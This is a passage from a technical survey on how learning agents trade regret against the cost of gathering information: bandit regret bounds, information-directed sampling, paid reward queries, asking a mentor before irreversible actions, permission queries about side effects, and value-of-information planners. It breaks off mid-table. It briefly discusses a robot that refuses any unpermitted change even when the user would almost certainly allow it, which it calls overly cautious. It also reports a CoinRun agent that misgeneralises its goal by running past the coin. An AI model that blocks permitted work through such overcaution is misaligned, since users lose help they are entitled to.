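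These figures are averages over a prior. The worst case is less favourable, according to *Functional Sequential Treatment Allocation* (2018). If the length of the trial depends only on N, worst-case regret grows at least as fast as N^(2/3). A long trial harms many patients if one treatment is much worse, while a short one misses small differences that add up over everyone treated later. If the doctors don't know N and so can't adjust the trial to it, worst-case regret grows in proportion to N. Worst-case regret can be lower if the doctors keep learning while they treat patients.

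Anscombe's doctors can at least stop early when the results are clear. To find the best rule, Jobjörnsson and Christensen measure the trial's progress as the share n/N and the treatment difference as

δ = μ√N/σ.

In these units, the problem depends only on the prior for δ, not on N or σ. If there are four times as many patients but differences are half as large, the doctors should therefore use the same rule in terms of shares. They need less evidence to justify stopping near the end, when few patients are left to benefit from further learning.

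Patients outside the trial often receive the standard treatment, say B, while the trial runs. Jobjörnsson and Christensen show that the stopping limits then become asymmetric. Delay harms these patients only if A is better, because they are already receiving B. The doctors should therefore need less evidence to switch to A than to settle on B. The same reasoning applies to an agent that keeps sending its usual report to most readers while it tests a new one on a few.

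Critics object that the model takes too little account of the ethics of giving trial patients a worse treatment. Later versions add an ethical penalty or limit the share of patients in the trial.

### How much regret the agent pays for information

A trial compares two options directly. When there are many options, and trying one may also tell the agent about others, the best policy is usually too hard to compute. *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling* (Russo and Van Roy, 2017) instead bounds the total regret in terms of how much regret the agent incurs to gain information.

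Their agent chooses an action in each of T periods and observes an outcome, which determines its reward. The difference between the highest and lowest possible rewards is at most 1. Let A* be the action that would be best if the agent knew the true reading. For each period,

- Δ is the expected regret of the agent's choice
- g is the expected fall in entropy of its belief about A*

The *information ratio* is

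Ψ = Δ²/g.

The entropy here is the entropy of the best action, not of the reading of the task. If two readings call for the same action, telling them apart does not reduce it.

The bound takes three steps. Suppose the ratio never exceeds some number λ. Then expected regret in each period is at most √(λg). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of these square roots over T periods is at most √(λT × total information gain). And the agent can't gain more information about A* than it lacked at the start, which is the initial entropy H. So

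BR(T) ≤ √(λHT).

Russo and Van Roy prove that some way of choosing always keeps the ratio at or below half the number of actions. With four actions, λ is 2. If each is equally likely to be best, H is ln 4 ≈ 1.386, measured with natural logarithms. Over 1,000 periods the bound is

√(2 × 1.386 × 1,000) ≈ 53,

or about 0.05 per period. A good prior lowers it. If the agent gives one action a probability of 0.85 and each of the others 0.05, H is 0.59 and the bound is 34. Richer feedback helps too. If every outcome shows what all four actions would have earned, λ falls to ½ and the bound for equally likely actions is 26.

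The bound is loose for the manager's reports. If the manager reveals the right convention after each report, the expected regret is 1.5 whether there is one report or five. With payoffs up to 10, λ = ½ and H = 0.423, the bound is 4.6 for one report and 10.3 for five. It is loose because λ is the highest possible ratio. The actual ratio is 0.15²/0.423 ≈ 0.053 on the first report, and the agent has no regret after that. Replacing λ with the actual average ratio gives exactly 1.5.

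If the manager never comments, delivering a report has positive expected regret but gives the agent no information, so the ratio is infinite and the bound doesn't apply. The model also assumes that a bad choice affects only the current period, so it doesn't cover mistakes that the agent can't undo.

### Information-directed sampling

*Information-directed sampling* chooses actions to minimise the ratio in each period. The agent usually has to randomise, though it never needs to mix more than two actions.

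Suppose readers accept an agent's familiar report layout half the time. They accept a new layout either 75% of the time, which has a probability of 0.2, or 25% of the time. The familiar layout has an expected regret of 0.05 and teaches the agent nothing. The new one has an expected regret of 0.2 and a gain of 0.085 in information. If the agent uses the new layout with probability p, the ratio is

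(0.05 + 0.15p)² / (0.085p).

This is smallest at p = 1/3, so the agent tries the new layout one time in three. If its belief that the new layout is better fell to 0.05, it would do so about one time in 18.

A one-step rule would never try the new layout. A single acceptance would raise the belief in it from 0.2 to 0.43 and its expected acceptance rate to 46%, still below the familiar layout's 50%. The first trial therefore has no immediate value, like the first old file. The agent stays with the familiar layout, and its regret grows by 0.05 per report, reaching 50 after 1,000 reports and 500 after 10,000. The general regret bound for information-directed sampling is about 22 after 1,000 reports and 71 after 10,000.

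Two popular methods have a different weakness, in that they never pick an action known to be inferior, even if it would reveal which action is best. *Thompson sampling* picks each action with the probability that it is the best one, while *upper confidence bound* methods pick the action with the highest plausible reward. Russo and Van Roy give an example with K candidate actions, each equally likely to be the one that gives a reward of 1 while the others give nothing. A further action gives at most ½, but its reward identifies the best candidate. With 100 candidates, trying them one by one takes 49.5 wrong guesses on average, whereas information-directed sampling takes the revealing action once and has a regret below 1.

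A question to a user often works like that revealing action, because it shows the agent how to do the task but doesn't do it. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (Lu, Van Roy and colleagues, 2021) treats each message in a conversation as an action, and a message might ask the user to clarify the task. The paper's regret analysis covers a single continuing stream of exchanges, not divided into separate episodes.

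An agent that measures information by what it reveals about the best action also avoids pointless questions. Suppose a shop can show a customer any selection of products, and the customer picks a favourite. Showing everything is always best, so the shop has nothing to learn about what to show. But an algorithm that gives enough weight to information about the customer's tastes would leave out the favourite to learn the second choice.

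In Russo and Van Roy's simulations of standard problems, information-directed sampling had lower regret than both popular methods. But they designed it for long series, and its choice depends only on the current belief, not on the number of tasks left. In the layout example, it would try the new layout with probability one third even on the last report, when no later report can benefit, whereas Anscombe's doctors would have stopped experimenting by then.

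### Learning only enough to do well

Finding the best action can take longer than the series of tasks lasts. In *Satisficing in Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning*, Russo and Van Roy (2018) have the agent look instead for a *satisficing* action, one that is close to the best but takes less information to find.

The simplest example has a huge number of options, whose rewards are independent and equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Trying an option reveals its reward exactly. Thompson sampling tries a new option almost every time, because some untried option is almost certainly better than anything found so far. A satisficing agent stops searching at the first option whose reward is at least 1 − ε.

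The best tolerance depends on the horizon. Let γ be a discount factor, so that each task counts γ times as much as the one before. This gives an effective horizon of about 1/(1 − γ) tasks. Searching takes about 1/ε attempts with an average regret of roughly ½, and the chosen option then falls short by ε/2 on average. The total is roughly

1/(2ε) + ε/[2(1 − γ)],

which is smallest when ε = √(1 − γ). For γ = 0.99, an effective horizon of 100 tasks, the agent should accept any reward above 0.9. Its total discounted regret is then at most 10, compared with 50 for Thompson sampling. For γ = 0.9999, it should hold out for 0.99, and the figures are 100 and 5,000.

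The general bound is similar in form to the one for information-directed sampling, but it replaces the entropy of the best action with the information needed to identify the satisficing one. With a million options, identifying the best requires 13.8 units of information, while identifying the first option within 0.1 of the top requires about 3.3. The regret bound must then include the accepted shortfall for every task. An agent that writes reports could use such a target to settle on a layout the manager likes well enough, without testing every layout.

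### When each observation has a fee

In all of these models the agent sees its reward for free. Users don't always assess what they receive, and asking them to do so takes up their time. In Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020), in *Active Reinforcement Learning*, the agent sees the reward for an action only if it pays a fee c. It earns the reward either way. Over n periods its regret is

E[Σₜ (μ* − Rₜ + cQₜ)],

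where μ* is the average reward of the best action, Rₜ is the reward in period t, and Qₜ is 1 if the agent pays to see it and 0 otherwise.

The fee changes how fast regret grows. Suppose two actions differ by d in average reward. Telling them apart takes about 1/d² observations. When rewards are visible, each observation costs at most d in regret, so the total is about 1/d. With a fee, the total is about c/d². The alternative is to ignore the difference, which could cost dn. The hardest case is the one in which learning and ignoring cost the same:

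- With visible rewards, d is about n^(−1/2) and regret is about n^(1/2).
- With a fee, d is about (c/n)^(1/3) and regret is about c^(1/3) n^(2/3).

For 10,000 periods and a fee of 1, these rough figures are 100 and 464. Counting the fee as regret also means that half the number of actions is no longer an upper limit on the information ratio, because an observation late in learning may reveal almost nothing but still costs c.

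An agent can't work out when to stop paying for information from the growth rate of regret alone. Krueger and colleagues point out that algorithms designed for the best growth rate ignore the size of the fee, since a constant can't change the exponent. But for an agent with five reports, raising the fee for the meeting from 6 to 8 changes the right decision. The agent needs to compare the actual fee with the value of the answer over its remaining tasks.

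Krueger and colleagues argue that when the agent knows the horizon, the best policy is to gather information for some number of periods and then never again. If the agent skips a period, it starts the next one with the same information but less time to use anything new it learns, so gathering more can only have become less attractive. Finding the exact stopping point is impractical because there are too many possible situations, on the order of 10⁴⁸ for six actions with yes-or-no rewards and 10,000 periods.

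They therefore propose an approximation, the *mind-changing cost heuristic*. The agent estimates m, the number of observations it would take for the second-best action to catch up with the best:

m = 2[(k + 1)d]², rounded up,

where k is the number of times it has tried the second-best action and d is the estimated difference. It pays for another observation only if cm is less than the regret it expects from committing now, multiplied by a factor that the designer chooses. With c = 2, d = 0.1 and k = 9, m is 2 and changing its mind would cost 4. If the expected regret is 20 and the factor is 1, the agent pays. With k = 99, m is 200 and the cost is 400, so it commits.

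Tests of the heuristic ran for 10,000 periods, with fees of 2 and 50. It never quite beat the competing methods, but it was more consistent when the fee changed. One of these methods estimated the value of several further observations together, and two others ignored the fee. In a problem with six actions and a fee of 2, the heuristic did slightly better than stopping at a preset time, and its results depended less on the exact setting.

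Krueger and colleagues also studied tasks with several steps, in which the agent has to decide which rewards are worth paying to see. One method simulates different numbers of queries and uses the number that does best. Another sets the number of queries for each reward to

k × (episodes left) × (value of knowing the reward) / c,

where k controls how readily the agent asks. With k = 1, 4,096 episodes left and a fee of 10, a reward whose exact value would add 0.01 per episode deserves about four queries. The formula uses the value of perfect information, although each query shows only one noisy sample.

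Neither method was better in every task. In a task where most states were unavoidable, the value-of-information method did better because it didn't query rewards that couldn't affect its choices. In a chain of ten states with a reward only at the end, it earned more reward than the simulation method but did worse overall after query fees. It also asked too little in early episodes, when answers would have been useful for longest. With the high fee, never asking did remarkably well in the chain, probably because the task was hard and the agent's prior was optimistic. Krueger and colleagues describe these experiments as preliminary. The experiments also assume that the user answers immediately and can assess only what the agent has just done.

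### Learning from human preferences

Users often find it easier to compare two results than to score one. In *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Information-Directed Sampling*, Qi, Yang and colleagues (2025) adapt information-directed sampling to such comparisons. In each of T episodes, the agent produces one sequence of actions with a fixed baseline policy and another with its current policy. A person then indicates which sequence they prefer.

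The agent chooses its current policy by adding the expected reward to a weighted measure of the information it expects to gain. Qi and colleagues group together environments in which the same policy earns nearly the same reward, and the agent learns a simplified version of the group that contains the true environment. Like a satisficing target, this saves the agent from learning details that hardly affect the result.

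They prove that Bayesian regret grows with the square root of T. With S states, A actions and H steps per episode, it is of order

H²√(SAT),

apart from logarithmic factors. They give a similar result for a simpler algorithm that is easier to run. The proofs assume that

- preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring one sequence rises smoothly with its advantage in total reward
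- the set of possible environments is compact, and their non-zero probability densities stay between fixed positive limits
- the agent's belief eventually concentrates on the true environment
- T is sufficiently large

The result depends heavily on the assumption about the agent's belief, which presupposes that the comparisons will eventually reveal what the agent needs to know. One step of the proof also looks doubtful, because the measure of information includes rewards that the agent never sees, but the proof bounds the total as if the agent had added those rewards to its data. If the data doesn't include them, the agent could count the same potential information again in every episode.

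The result doesn't settle when to stop asking the person, because the agent requests one comparison per episode, without penalty, until the series ends. The regret also leaves out the baseline policy's results, which would matter if a user were affected by both policies. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that an earlier method by Wu and Sun does account for the number of queries.

The bound is also uninformative for short series. With 20 states, 5 actions and 10 steps per episode, the expression above equals 1,000√T, while the worst possible regret is 10 per episode, or 10T in total. Even if the omitted factors came to only 1, the bound would not fall below 10T until the person had made more than 10,000 comparisons.

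## Asking before actions that cannot be undone

In the example of twelve reports due one after another, the agent could learn from a wrong first report, so knowing the convention in advance was worth only 1.5. Suppose instead that the manager gives the work to somebody else after a wrong report. A wrong guess now loses all twelve reports, worth 120, so advance knowledge is worth 0.15 × 120 = 18. The agent is no more likely to guess wrong, but it can't use what it learns from the mistake.

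If an agent knows what a mistake would cause and has sound probabilities, it can include the loss in its payoffs without changing the Bellman equation. The problem is harder when the agent still has to learn which actions do permanent harm.

### What standard guarantees take for granted

Most learning algorithms find out about an action by trying it. Their regret bounds hold because the theory limits the damage in one of these ways:

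- Payoffs stay within fixed limits and each choice affects only the current round, as in the bounds for information-directed sampling.
- The agent starts afresh at regular intervals, or can always get from any state to any other.
- The theory compares the agent with the best policy from the states that the agent itself has reached, and ignores how it got there.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) uses a problem called Heaven or Hell to show what goes wrong otherwise. One action leads to high rewards forever and another to low rewards forever. Nothing tells the agent which is which, so it has to guess, and it can never recover from a wrong guess. By the last of the three standards, an agent in Hell has no further regret, because all its actions there are equally bad.

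A bound on total regret can also allow too much harm. Over T = 10,000 rounds, a total regret of √T is 100, which would usually count as a good result. But if each round's regret is a probability of disaster, this total allows a 1% risk in every round. The chance of avoiding disaster in all 10,000 rounds is 0.99^10,000, which is practically zero.

### Maximising the chance of avoiding catastrophe

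Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, therefore replace the sum of payoffs with a product. In each of T rounds, the agent sees an input xₜ that describes the current case. It then chooses an action yₜ or queries a *mentor*, who shows it what they would do in that case. The payoff μₜ(xₜ, yₜ) is the probability that the action causes no catastrophe, meaning no irreparable harm, given that none has happened so far. The agent's chance of getting through all the rounds is

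Πₜ μₜ(xₜ, yₜ).

The agent's regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus its own. If the mentor would avoid catastrophe with probability 0.99 and the agent with probability 0.95, its regret is 0.04.

The agent never sees these payoffs, because in practice people learn whether a disaster happened but not how likely it was. All its information comes from the mentor. Plaut and colleagues want an algorithm whose total regret and share of rounds spent querying the mentor both fall to zero as T grows.

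For example, an agent might have to clear out a company's shared drive. Deleting a file is permanent, and keeping one can also do permanent harm if it later leaks. The agent can ask the records manager about any file, but it shouldn't need to ask about most of them.

### Why occasional questions can fail

In general, no algorithm meets both demands. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the share of rounds in which the agent queries the mentor falls to zero, worst-case regret tends to 1. In that worst case, the mentor is perfectly safe but the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. This is true even if the inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1 and the agent knows them all in advance.

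To see why, let each file's age be a number between 0 and 1, and divide this range into f equal bands. In every band, one of the two actions (keep or delete) has no risk. The other's risk is zero at the edges of the band and rises to L/(2f) in the middle, where L limits how fast the risk can change with age. Both actions are safe at the edges, so the safe action can differ from one band to the next without a jump in risk. A question about one band therefore gives no information about the others.

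With L = 1, a million files, 10,000 bands and 1,000 queries, the agent never asks about at least 9,000 of the bands. It can only guess in those bands, so it chooses the wrong action for about 450,000 files. Each wrong action has an average risk of 1 in 40,000 of causing catastrophe, so the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether is about 1 in 77,000.

The proof requires the number of bands to grow faster than the number of queries but more slowly than the number of files. With one band per file, each mistake would do so little harm that the agent could make a million of them and still have a fair chance.

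### When the agent can learn the mentor's policy

The mentor in that example follows no pattern from band to band. The agent can do much better if it knows that the mentor's policy belongs to a class simple enough to learn. A common measure of simplicity is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of inputs for which the class contains every possible combination of actions. The policies in the example have a VC dimension of f, which grows without limit. Policies that delete all files above some cut-off age have a VC dimension of 1, because a cut-off can keep or delete any single file but cannot delete the newer of two files and keep the older.

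Plaut and colleagues' positive result makes three main assumptions:

- The agent knows a class of policies that includes the mentor's.
- The class has a finite VC dimension, and no group of inputs is more than a fixed number of times as likely as it would be if all inputs were equally likely. If an adversary can choose the exact inputs, the class must have a finite *Littlestone dimension*, which is a stricter requirement that the cut-off policies don't meet.
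- The mentor's policy allows *local generalisation*. If the agent copies what the mentor did for a similar input, the risk rises by at most L times the distance between the two inputs.

The algorithm works as follows:

1. Make a finite list of policies that approximates the class, and give them equal weights.
2. In each round, query the mentor with a small fixed probability. After an answer, reduce the weights of the policies that disagree with it, and provisionally choose the action of a policy that fits the answer best.
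3. In a round without a random query, draw a policy at random in proportion to the weights and provisionally choose its action.
4. Check whether the mentor took the same action for a similar input in an earlier round. If no saved case is close enough, query the mentor, take the mentor's action and save the case.
5. Otherwise, take the chosen action.

The weights limit how many mistakes the agent makes, and the check for similar cases limits the harm from each. Suppose the agent wants to delete a file of age 0.4999, and the mentor earlier deleted one of age 0.5. Even if the mentor would have kept this file, deleting it adds at most 0.0001 × L to the risk.

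If n numbers describe each input, the agent makes about T^(1/(2n+1)) mistakes, each adding a risk of at most about T^(−2/(2n+1)). As T grows, the risk per mistake falls faster than the number of mistakes rises, so the total added risk also falls, to at most about T^(−1/(2n+1)). The table shows the result for inputs described by one number (n = 1), such as age, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors.

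| Rounds | Mistakes | Added risk per mistake | Total added risk | Rounds with a query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 32% |
| 1 million | 100 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 10% |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | 0.000001 | 0.001 | 3% |

The agent needs local generalisation, though it doesn't have to know L or the payoffs. If any departure from the mentor's action could be fatal, however similar the situation is to an earlier one, the agent would have to avoid every mistake.

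### Earning rewards as well as avoiding harm

An agent that only avoids catastrophe may achieve little else. Plaut, Zhu and Russell left open whether an agent could also earn high rewards in a Markov decision process with irreversible actions and no second attempt. Plaut and colleagues showed in 2025 that it can.

Regret here is the difference between the mentor's rewards and the agent's when both start from the same state and act separately. An agent in Hell therefore accumulates regret for as long as the mentor would have been in Heaven. As before, the algorithm follows a standard learning method in familiar states and asks in unfamiliar ones.

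The proof treats leaving the mentor's path as the catastrophe. If the total probability of straying is small, the agent can lose at most T rewards with that small probability. Regret in the decision process is therefore at most T + 1 times the regret for avoiding catastrophe. Because the latter falls to zero as T grows, the average regret per step does too. Both regret and the number of queries grow at a rate of about

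T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)).

Plaut and colleagues believe this is the first such guarantee for decision processes with irreversible actions and infinitely many states. Earlier results by Maillard and colleagues and by Kosoy assumed a finite number of states, so an agent with enough time could ask about each one.

### Side effects that the user never mentioned

The mentor in these models can show the right action for any case, but a user may only be able to say which things the agent is allowed to change. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) studies a robot that has to turn off a switch across an office. The quickest route would dirty a carpet. On other routes, the robot would have to open a door and perhaps move a box that might hold something fragile. The user hasn't said whether the robot may do any of these things.

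The robot classes each feature of its surroundings as free (it may change the feature), locked (it may not) or unknown. It treats every unknown feature as locked until the user says otherwise. If it already has a safe route, it asks questions only to find a better one.

Most unknown features aren't worth asking about. To find those that are, the robot first plans as if all unknown features were free, and finds it would cross the carpet. It then plans with the carpet locked, and finds it would move box 1 and open the door. It adds these to its list of relevant features and repeats with different combinations locked until no new features appear. The robot never adds a third box, because no answer about the other features would lead it to move that box. Four features are relevant, and the algorithm can skip 11 of their 16 combinations.

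Suppose the routes have the following values:

| Route | Features changed | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Across the carpet | Carpet | 10 |
| Past box 1 | Box 1 and door | 9 |
| Past box 2 | Box 2 and door | 8 |
| Around the boxes | Door | 6 |
| Long detour | None | 4 |

The robot may interrupt the user once, to ask about k features. It chooses its query by minimax regret, where regret is how much better off it could have been if it had asked about a different set of k features. Suppose k is 1. If the robot asks about the carpet, the worst case is that only the door is free. The robot then takes the detour, worth 4, when asking about the door would have led to a route worth 6, so its regret is 2. If it asks about the door or a box and only the carpet is free, its regret is 6. The robot should therefore ask about the carpet, since that keeps its worst-case regret lowest.

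If k is 2, it should ask about the carpet and the door. In the worst case, the user would allow it to open the door and move box 1 but not to cross the carpet, which gives a regret of 9 − 6 = 3. Any other pair of questions has a maximum regret of at least 5.

Zhang and colleagues tested their method on 1,500 random layouts with ten carpets each. It found the same queries as an exhaustive search in much less time. A greedy method did about as well when the robot could ask about only a few features, but it fell behind as that number grew. All methods did well once the robot could ask about nearly everything.

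### Asking until a safe plan is found or ruled out

Sometimes the robot starts without a plan it knows is safe. In *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020), the robot asks about one feature at a time until it either finds a safe plan or proves that none exists. It tries to ask as few questions as possible on average.

Imagine two routes that both go through a door. One also requires moving a box and the other crossing a carpet. The user would allow the robot to open the door with probability 0.5, and to change each of the other two with probability 0.6. It might seem natural to start with the box or the carpet, since permission is more likely. But if the door is locked, neither route is possible and the robot can stop. Asking about the door first takes

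1 + 0.5 × (1 + 0.4) = 1.7

questions on average, compared with 2.24 for starting with the box or the carpet.

The best order takes too long to compute when there are many features, so Zhang and colleagues use the fact that the robot is working towards one of two proofs. To prove that no safe plan exists, it must find a locked feature on every route. To prove that one exists, it must find a free feature in every *blocking set*, a set of features that would close off every route if all of them were locked, but not if any one were free. The blocking sets here are the door alone, and the box and carpet together.

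Their simpler method scores each feature by adding two products. The first is the probability that the feature is free times the share of blocking sets that contain it. The second is the probability that the feature is locked times the share of routes that use it. The door scores 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75, while the box and the carpet score 0.5 each, so the robot asks about the door.

This score can lead the robot to ask more questions than necessary when a safe plan is very likely or very unlikely to exist. If the door is free with probability 0.9 and the box and the carpet with probability 0.1 each, the robot still asks about the door first and needs 2.71 questions on average. A second method also considers how likely a safe plan is. With this method, the robot asks about the box or the carpet first, because it will probably have to prove that there is no safe plan, and it needs 2.09 questions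 on average.

In simulations with 10 to 14 carpets, both methods needed nearly as few questions as the best possible order. With 14 carpets, finding that order took about 41 seconds per question, far longer than either method took. The second method came slightly closer to the optimum than the first but took slightly more time.

Neither of Zhang and colleagues' papers compares the burden of asking a question with the harm it might prevent. The robot won't make a change without permission, even if the user would almost certainly allow it. This is sensible if the robot might break something fragile, but overly cautious if it wants to open a door that it can close again. The 2018 paper suggests a partial remedy, which is to let the robot ask whether it may change a feature on the condition that it restores the feature by the end.

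### If the mentor is unsafe or unavailable

Low regret relative to a mentor does not make an agent safe if the mentor is unsafe. A mentor who causes a catastrophe in one round out of 10,000, on average, has only a 37% chance of getting through 10,000 rounds without one. An agent that does equally well has zero regret and the same chance of avoiding a catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues accept this, and suggest that people should perhaps avoid high-stakes applications for which they can't find a mentor who is almost always safe. Kosoy's earlier method is less demanding in one respect, because its agent can eventually outperform the mentor, provided the mentor always acts safely and sometimes takes the best action. However, the agent must do Bayesian calculations that are practical only in simple settings.

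An agent with no mentor may still have the option of doing nothing. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) gives this option a payoff of zero, while acting has a payoff of at most 1 but no lower limit. The agent starts with a policy that works well for familiar inputs, and the payoff from acting falls by at most L for each unit of distance from those inputs.

The agent acts only on inputs within a distance of about ln T. For a million rounds, this distance is 13.8, so no action has an expected loss of much more than 13.8 × L. Within that distance, the agent divides the inputs into small cells and keeps acting in each cell until the results show that acting there does harm, so it learns from mistakes that are bad but not catastrophic. Average regret falls to zero for any fixed distribution of inputs, although it may fall very slowly if unfamiliar inputs are common. If all the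 inputs are far from familiar ones, no algorithm can guarantee that average regret falls to zero.

Doing nothing can also be unsafe. An agent that deletes files can leave one alone for a day, but a surgical robot can't safely stop halfway through an operation.

### The number of questions

Under these guarantees, the share of rounds with a query eventually becomes small, but this can take a long time. For the 2025 algorithm, the share after T rounds is roughly T^(−1/(2n+2)), ignoring constants, where n is how many numbers describe each input. It falls to 10% after 10,000 rounds if n is 1, a million if n is 2, and 10²² if n is 10. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds are barely sublinear when n is large. They expect that starting with recorded examples would help considerably, since the agent currently has to learn everything by asking.

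Questions about unfamiliar cases should be most frequent at the start, when the agent has no saved cases. But the random questions continue at the same rate until the last round, when the answer can no longer help with later cases.

Plaut and colleagues also keep regret and the number of queries as separate goals, because they see no clear way to weigh one against the other. An agent that can quantify the harm doesn't have this problem. If a catastrophe is a loss of 100,000 and a query is a loss of 0.3, a question is worth asking whenever it lowers the probability of catastrophe by more than 3 in a million. Preventing permanent harm usually justifies many more questions than preventing a wrong report, but not an unlimited number.

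### Recognising an unfamiliar case

All these rules for asking a mentor rely on the agent noticing when a case is new. The algorithms of Plaut and colleagues assume that the agent can measure the distance between cases perfectly, and that nearby cases carry similar risks. For instance, spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm look almost the same on an X-ray, but if the risk of cancer rose sharply above 3 mm, the agent's measure would have to place them far apart.

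An earlier paper, *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), tested how well an agent notices such differences in CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin. The coin was always at the far right in training but could be anywhere in the 1,000 test levels. In those levels, the agent tended to run past the coin to the right-hand wall. It could ask a second agent, trained on levels like those in the test, what to do.

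Asking for help improved results even when the agent rarely asked. But when the agent asked because it was unsure which action to take, it mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after it had missed the coin. Asking when a detector flagged an unusual observation worked better. Asking at random times did about as well as the detector and beat all five rules based on uncertainty, probably because the random questions often came early in a level.

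Trinh and colleagues trained one rule for when to ask using screen images from the test levels themselves, and it did far better than any of these methods. It asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. A similar rule that used the agent's internal representation of the screen asked less often with the coin present (6.1%) than without it (13.4%). The representation apparently didn't include the coin, because in training the agent could succeed just by running to the right.

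This was a small game-playing agent, so the result is only weak evidence of how well current language models recognise unfamiliar requests. But no rule for asking can take into account something the agent doesn't represent. Zhang and colleagues' robot has the same limitation, because it can ask only about features on its list. If the list includes the doors but not the cat, the robot can ask whether it may leave a door open, but not whether the cat may get out.

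## Value of information in planners that question a user

Before every question, a planner based on value of information simulates the possible answers to weigh the question's benefit against its burden, which Zhang and colleagues' robot never did.

### The algorithm

1. List the possible readings of the task and give each a probability.
2. Find the best plan under this belief. Its expected payoff is V(b).
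3. For each candidate question, simulate the answer under every reading. For each possible answer, update the belief and find the best plan again.
4. Average the expected payoffs of these plans, weighting each by the probability of its answer. Subtract V(b) and the cost of the question.
5. If the highest result is positive, ask that question, update the belief with the real answer and return to step 2. Otherwise, carry out the best plan.

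Suppose the agent with the quarterly report can ask the manager, with a penalty of 0.5, or open one old file, with a penalty of 0.1. The manager's answer resolves the agent's uncertainty and is worth 1.5, so asking has a net value of 1. The file can't change the plan, so opening it has a net value of −0.1, and the agent asks the manager instead.

This rule looks only one step ahead, so it misses the combined value of several old files. Planners still use it because looking further ahead takes much more computation. With five candidate questions and two possible answers to each, an agent looking one question ahead has to plan for 10 new beliefs. Looking two questions ahead adds another 100, and three adds another 1,000.

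### Expected Myopic Gain

Cohn, Maxim and colleagues published a version of this algorithm in *Selecting Operator Queries using Expected Myopic Gain* (2010). Their agent, such as a robotic vehicle, acts for a human operator in a Markov decision process. It is uncertain about either the operator's rewards or the effects of its own actions, and it can ask the operator about one state or action at a time. The method is "myopic" because the agent considers only the next question, although it evaluates the resulting policy over the whole task.

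Let a₀ be the best plan before the question, and let aₒ be the best plan after answer o, when the belief is bₒ. The gain from that answer is

Σ bₒ(θ) [U(aₒ, θ) − U(a₀, θ)].

Both plans are valued under the new belief, because an answer can lower the expected payoff without being useless or harmful. When the first old file points to calendar quarters, the agent's expected payoff falls from 8.5 to 5.86, but the gain is zero because the plan stays the same. Subtracting the old payoff from the new one would give a loss of 2.64, even though the file didn't make the report any worse. If the manager answers "calendar", the plan changes and the gain is 10. The value of information is the gain averaged over all possible answers.

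Cohn and colleagues prove that the rule is optimal when the agent can ask exactly one question, must ask it in its current state, and commits after the answer to a policy that it never changes.

The rule was tested on small problems, including a grid of nine squares with a goal worth 1 and two squares with penalties of 2 and 10. The agent could ask about the effect of one move in one square. The rule selected a question about a move in the square where a slip on the way to the goal would do the most harm. The answer was worth 0.715 on average, compared with 0.382 for a random question and 0.740 for the best single question in hindsight.

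The rule also did well when the agent could ask two questions in a row. On the grid, the two answers were worth 1.17 together, compared with 1.25 for the best fixed pair of questions. When the agent was unsure about rewards instead of moves, its two questions were worth 2.31, compared with 2.13 for the best fixed pair. The agent can beat the best fixed pair because it can choose its second question after hearing the first answer.

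When the second condition fails, the agent may ask questions that aren't worth asking, because it ignores what it will learn anyway. In a smaller problem, the rule valued a question at 0.0212, but the question added only 0.0164 if the agent then happened to receive one more piece of information, and 0.0121 if it received two more.

### Which questions to consider

The algorithm needs a list of candidate questions. Cohn, Singh and Durfee (2014), in *Characterizing EVOI-Sufficient k-Response Query Sets in Decision Problems*, studied which questions belong on that list if each must have exactly k possible answers. (EVOI stands for expected value of information.)

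When an agent can ask only one question, it only needs to consider questions of the form "Which of these k plans is best?" No other question with k answers can be worth more. For any other question, the agent would adopt some plan after each answer, so it could instead ask the user to choose among those plans. Whichever interpretation of the task is correct, the user would pick the best plan on the list, which is at least as good as the one the original question would have led to.

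This is no longer true when the agent can ask several questions. Suppose four readings are equally likely, each has its own plan, and only the right plan is worth anything. The agent can ask two questions with two possible answers each. If it starts with "Plan A or plan B?", a user who wants C or D still has to pick one of them, say A. After the answer "A", three plans remain possible and one question can't separate them, so the agent ends up with the right plan at most three times in four. If it first asks whether the best plan is one of A and B or one of C and D, it can always find the right plan with its second question.

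Cohn and colleagues prove that questions about groups of plans are always sufficient. They also show that choosing the best series of n questions, each with k answers, reduces to choosing the best single question about kⁿ plans (four plans in the example).

These results limit the number of answers but do not account for how hard each question is. A passenger in a robotic car may find it harder to compare two complete routes than to choose between saving $1 and arriving ten minutes earlier.

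### Using a language model to estimate the parts

Expected Myopic Gain needs a mathematical model of the task and of the operator's answers. A request such as "book a flight to London" comes with neither, so Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, have a language model estimate the missing parts. The model assigns probabilities to the possible readings of the request, suggests a few questions, each with a fixed set of answers, and predicts how a user would answer under each reading. It then re-estimates the probabilities for each possible answer, as if the user had given it. Simple arithmetic on these estimates gives the net value of each question.

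They tested this method in four domains:

- Guessing an animal from a list of 100, where a correct guess is worth 1.
- Diagnosing a patient from a list of 15 diseases, where a correct diagnosis is worth 10.
- Predicting which of three flights a user would choose, given five earlier choices.
- Buying a product in a simulated online shop after the researchers removed details such as size or colour from the request. Another language model scored the purchase from 0 to 1.

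The alternatives were to ask nothing, to ask a fixed number of questions, to let the model decide when it was ready, or to ask until its stated confidence reached 50%, 70% or 90%. The table shows GPT-4.1's results after subtracting the cost of questions. The combined score for animals and diagnoses corresponds to ten animal games plus one diagnosis.

| Task | Cost per question | Best alternative | Its score | Value of information |
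|---|---|---|---|---|
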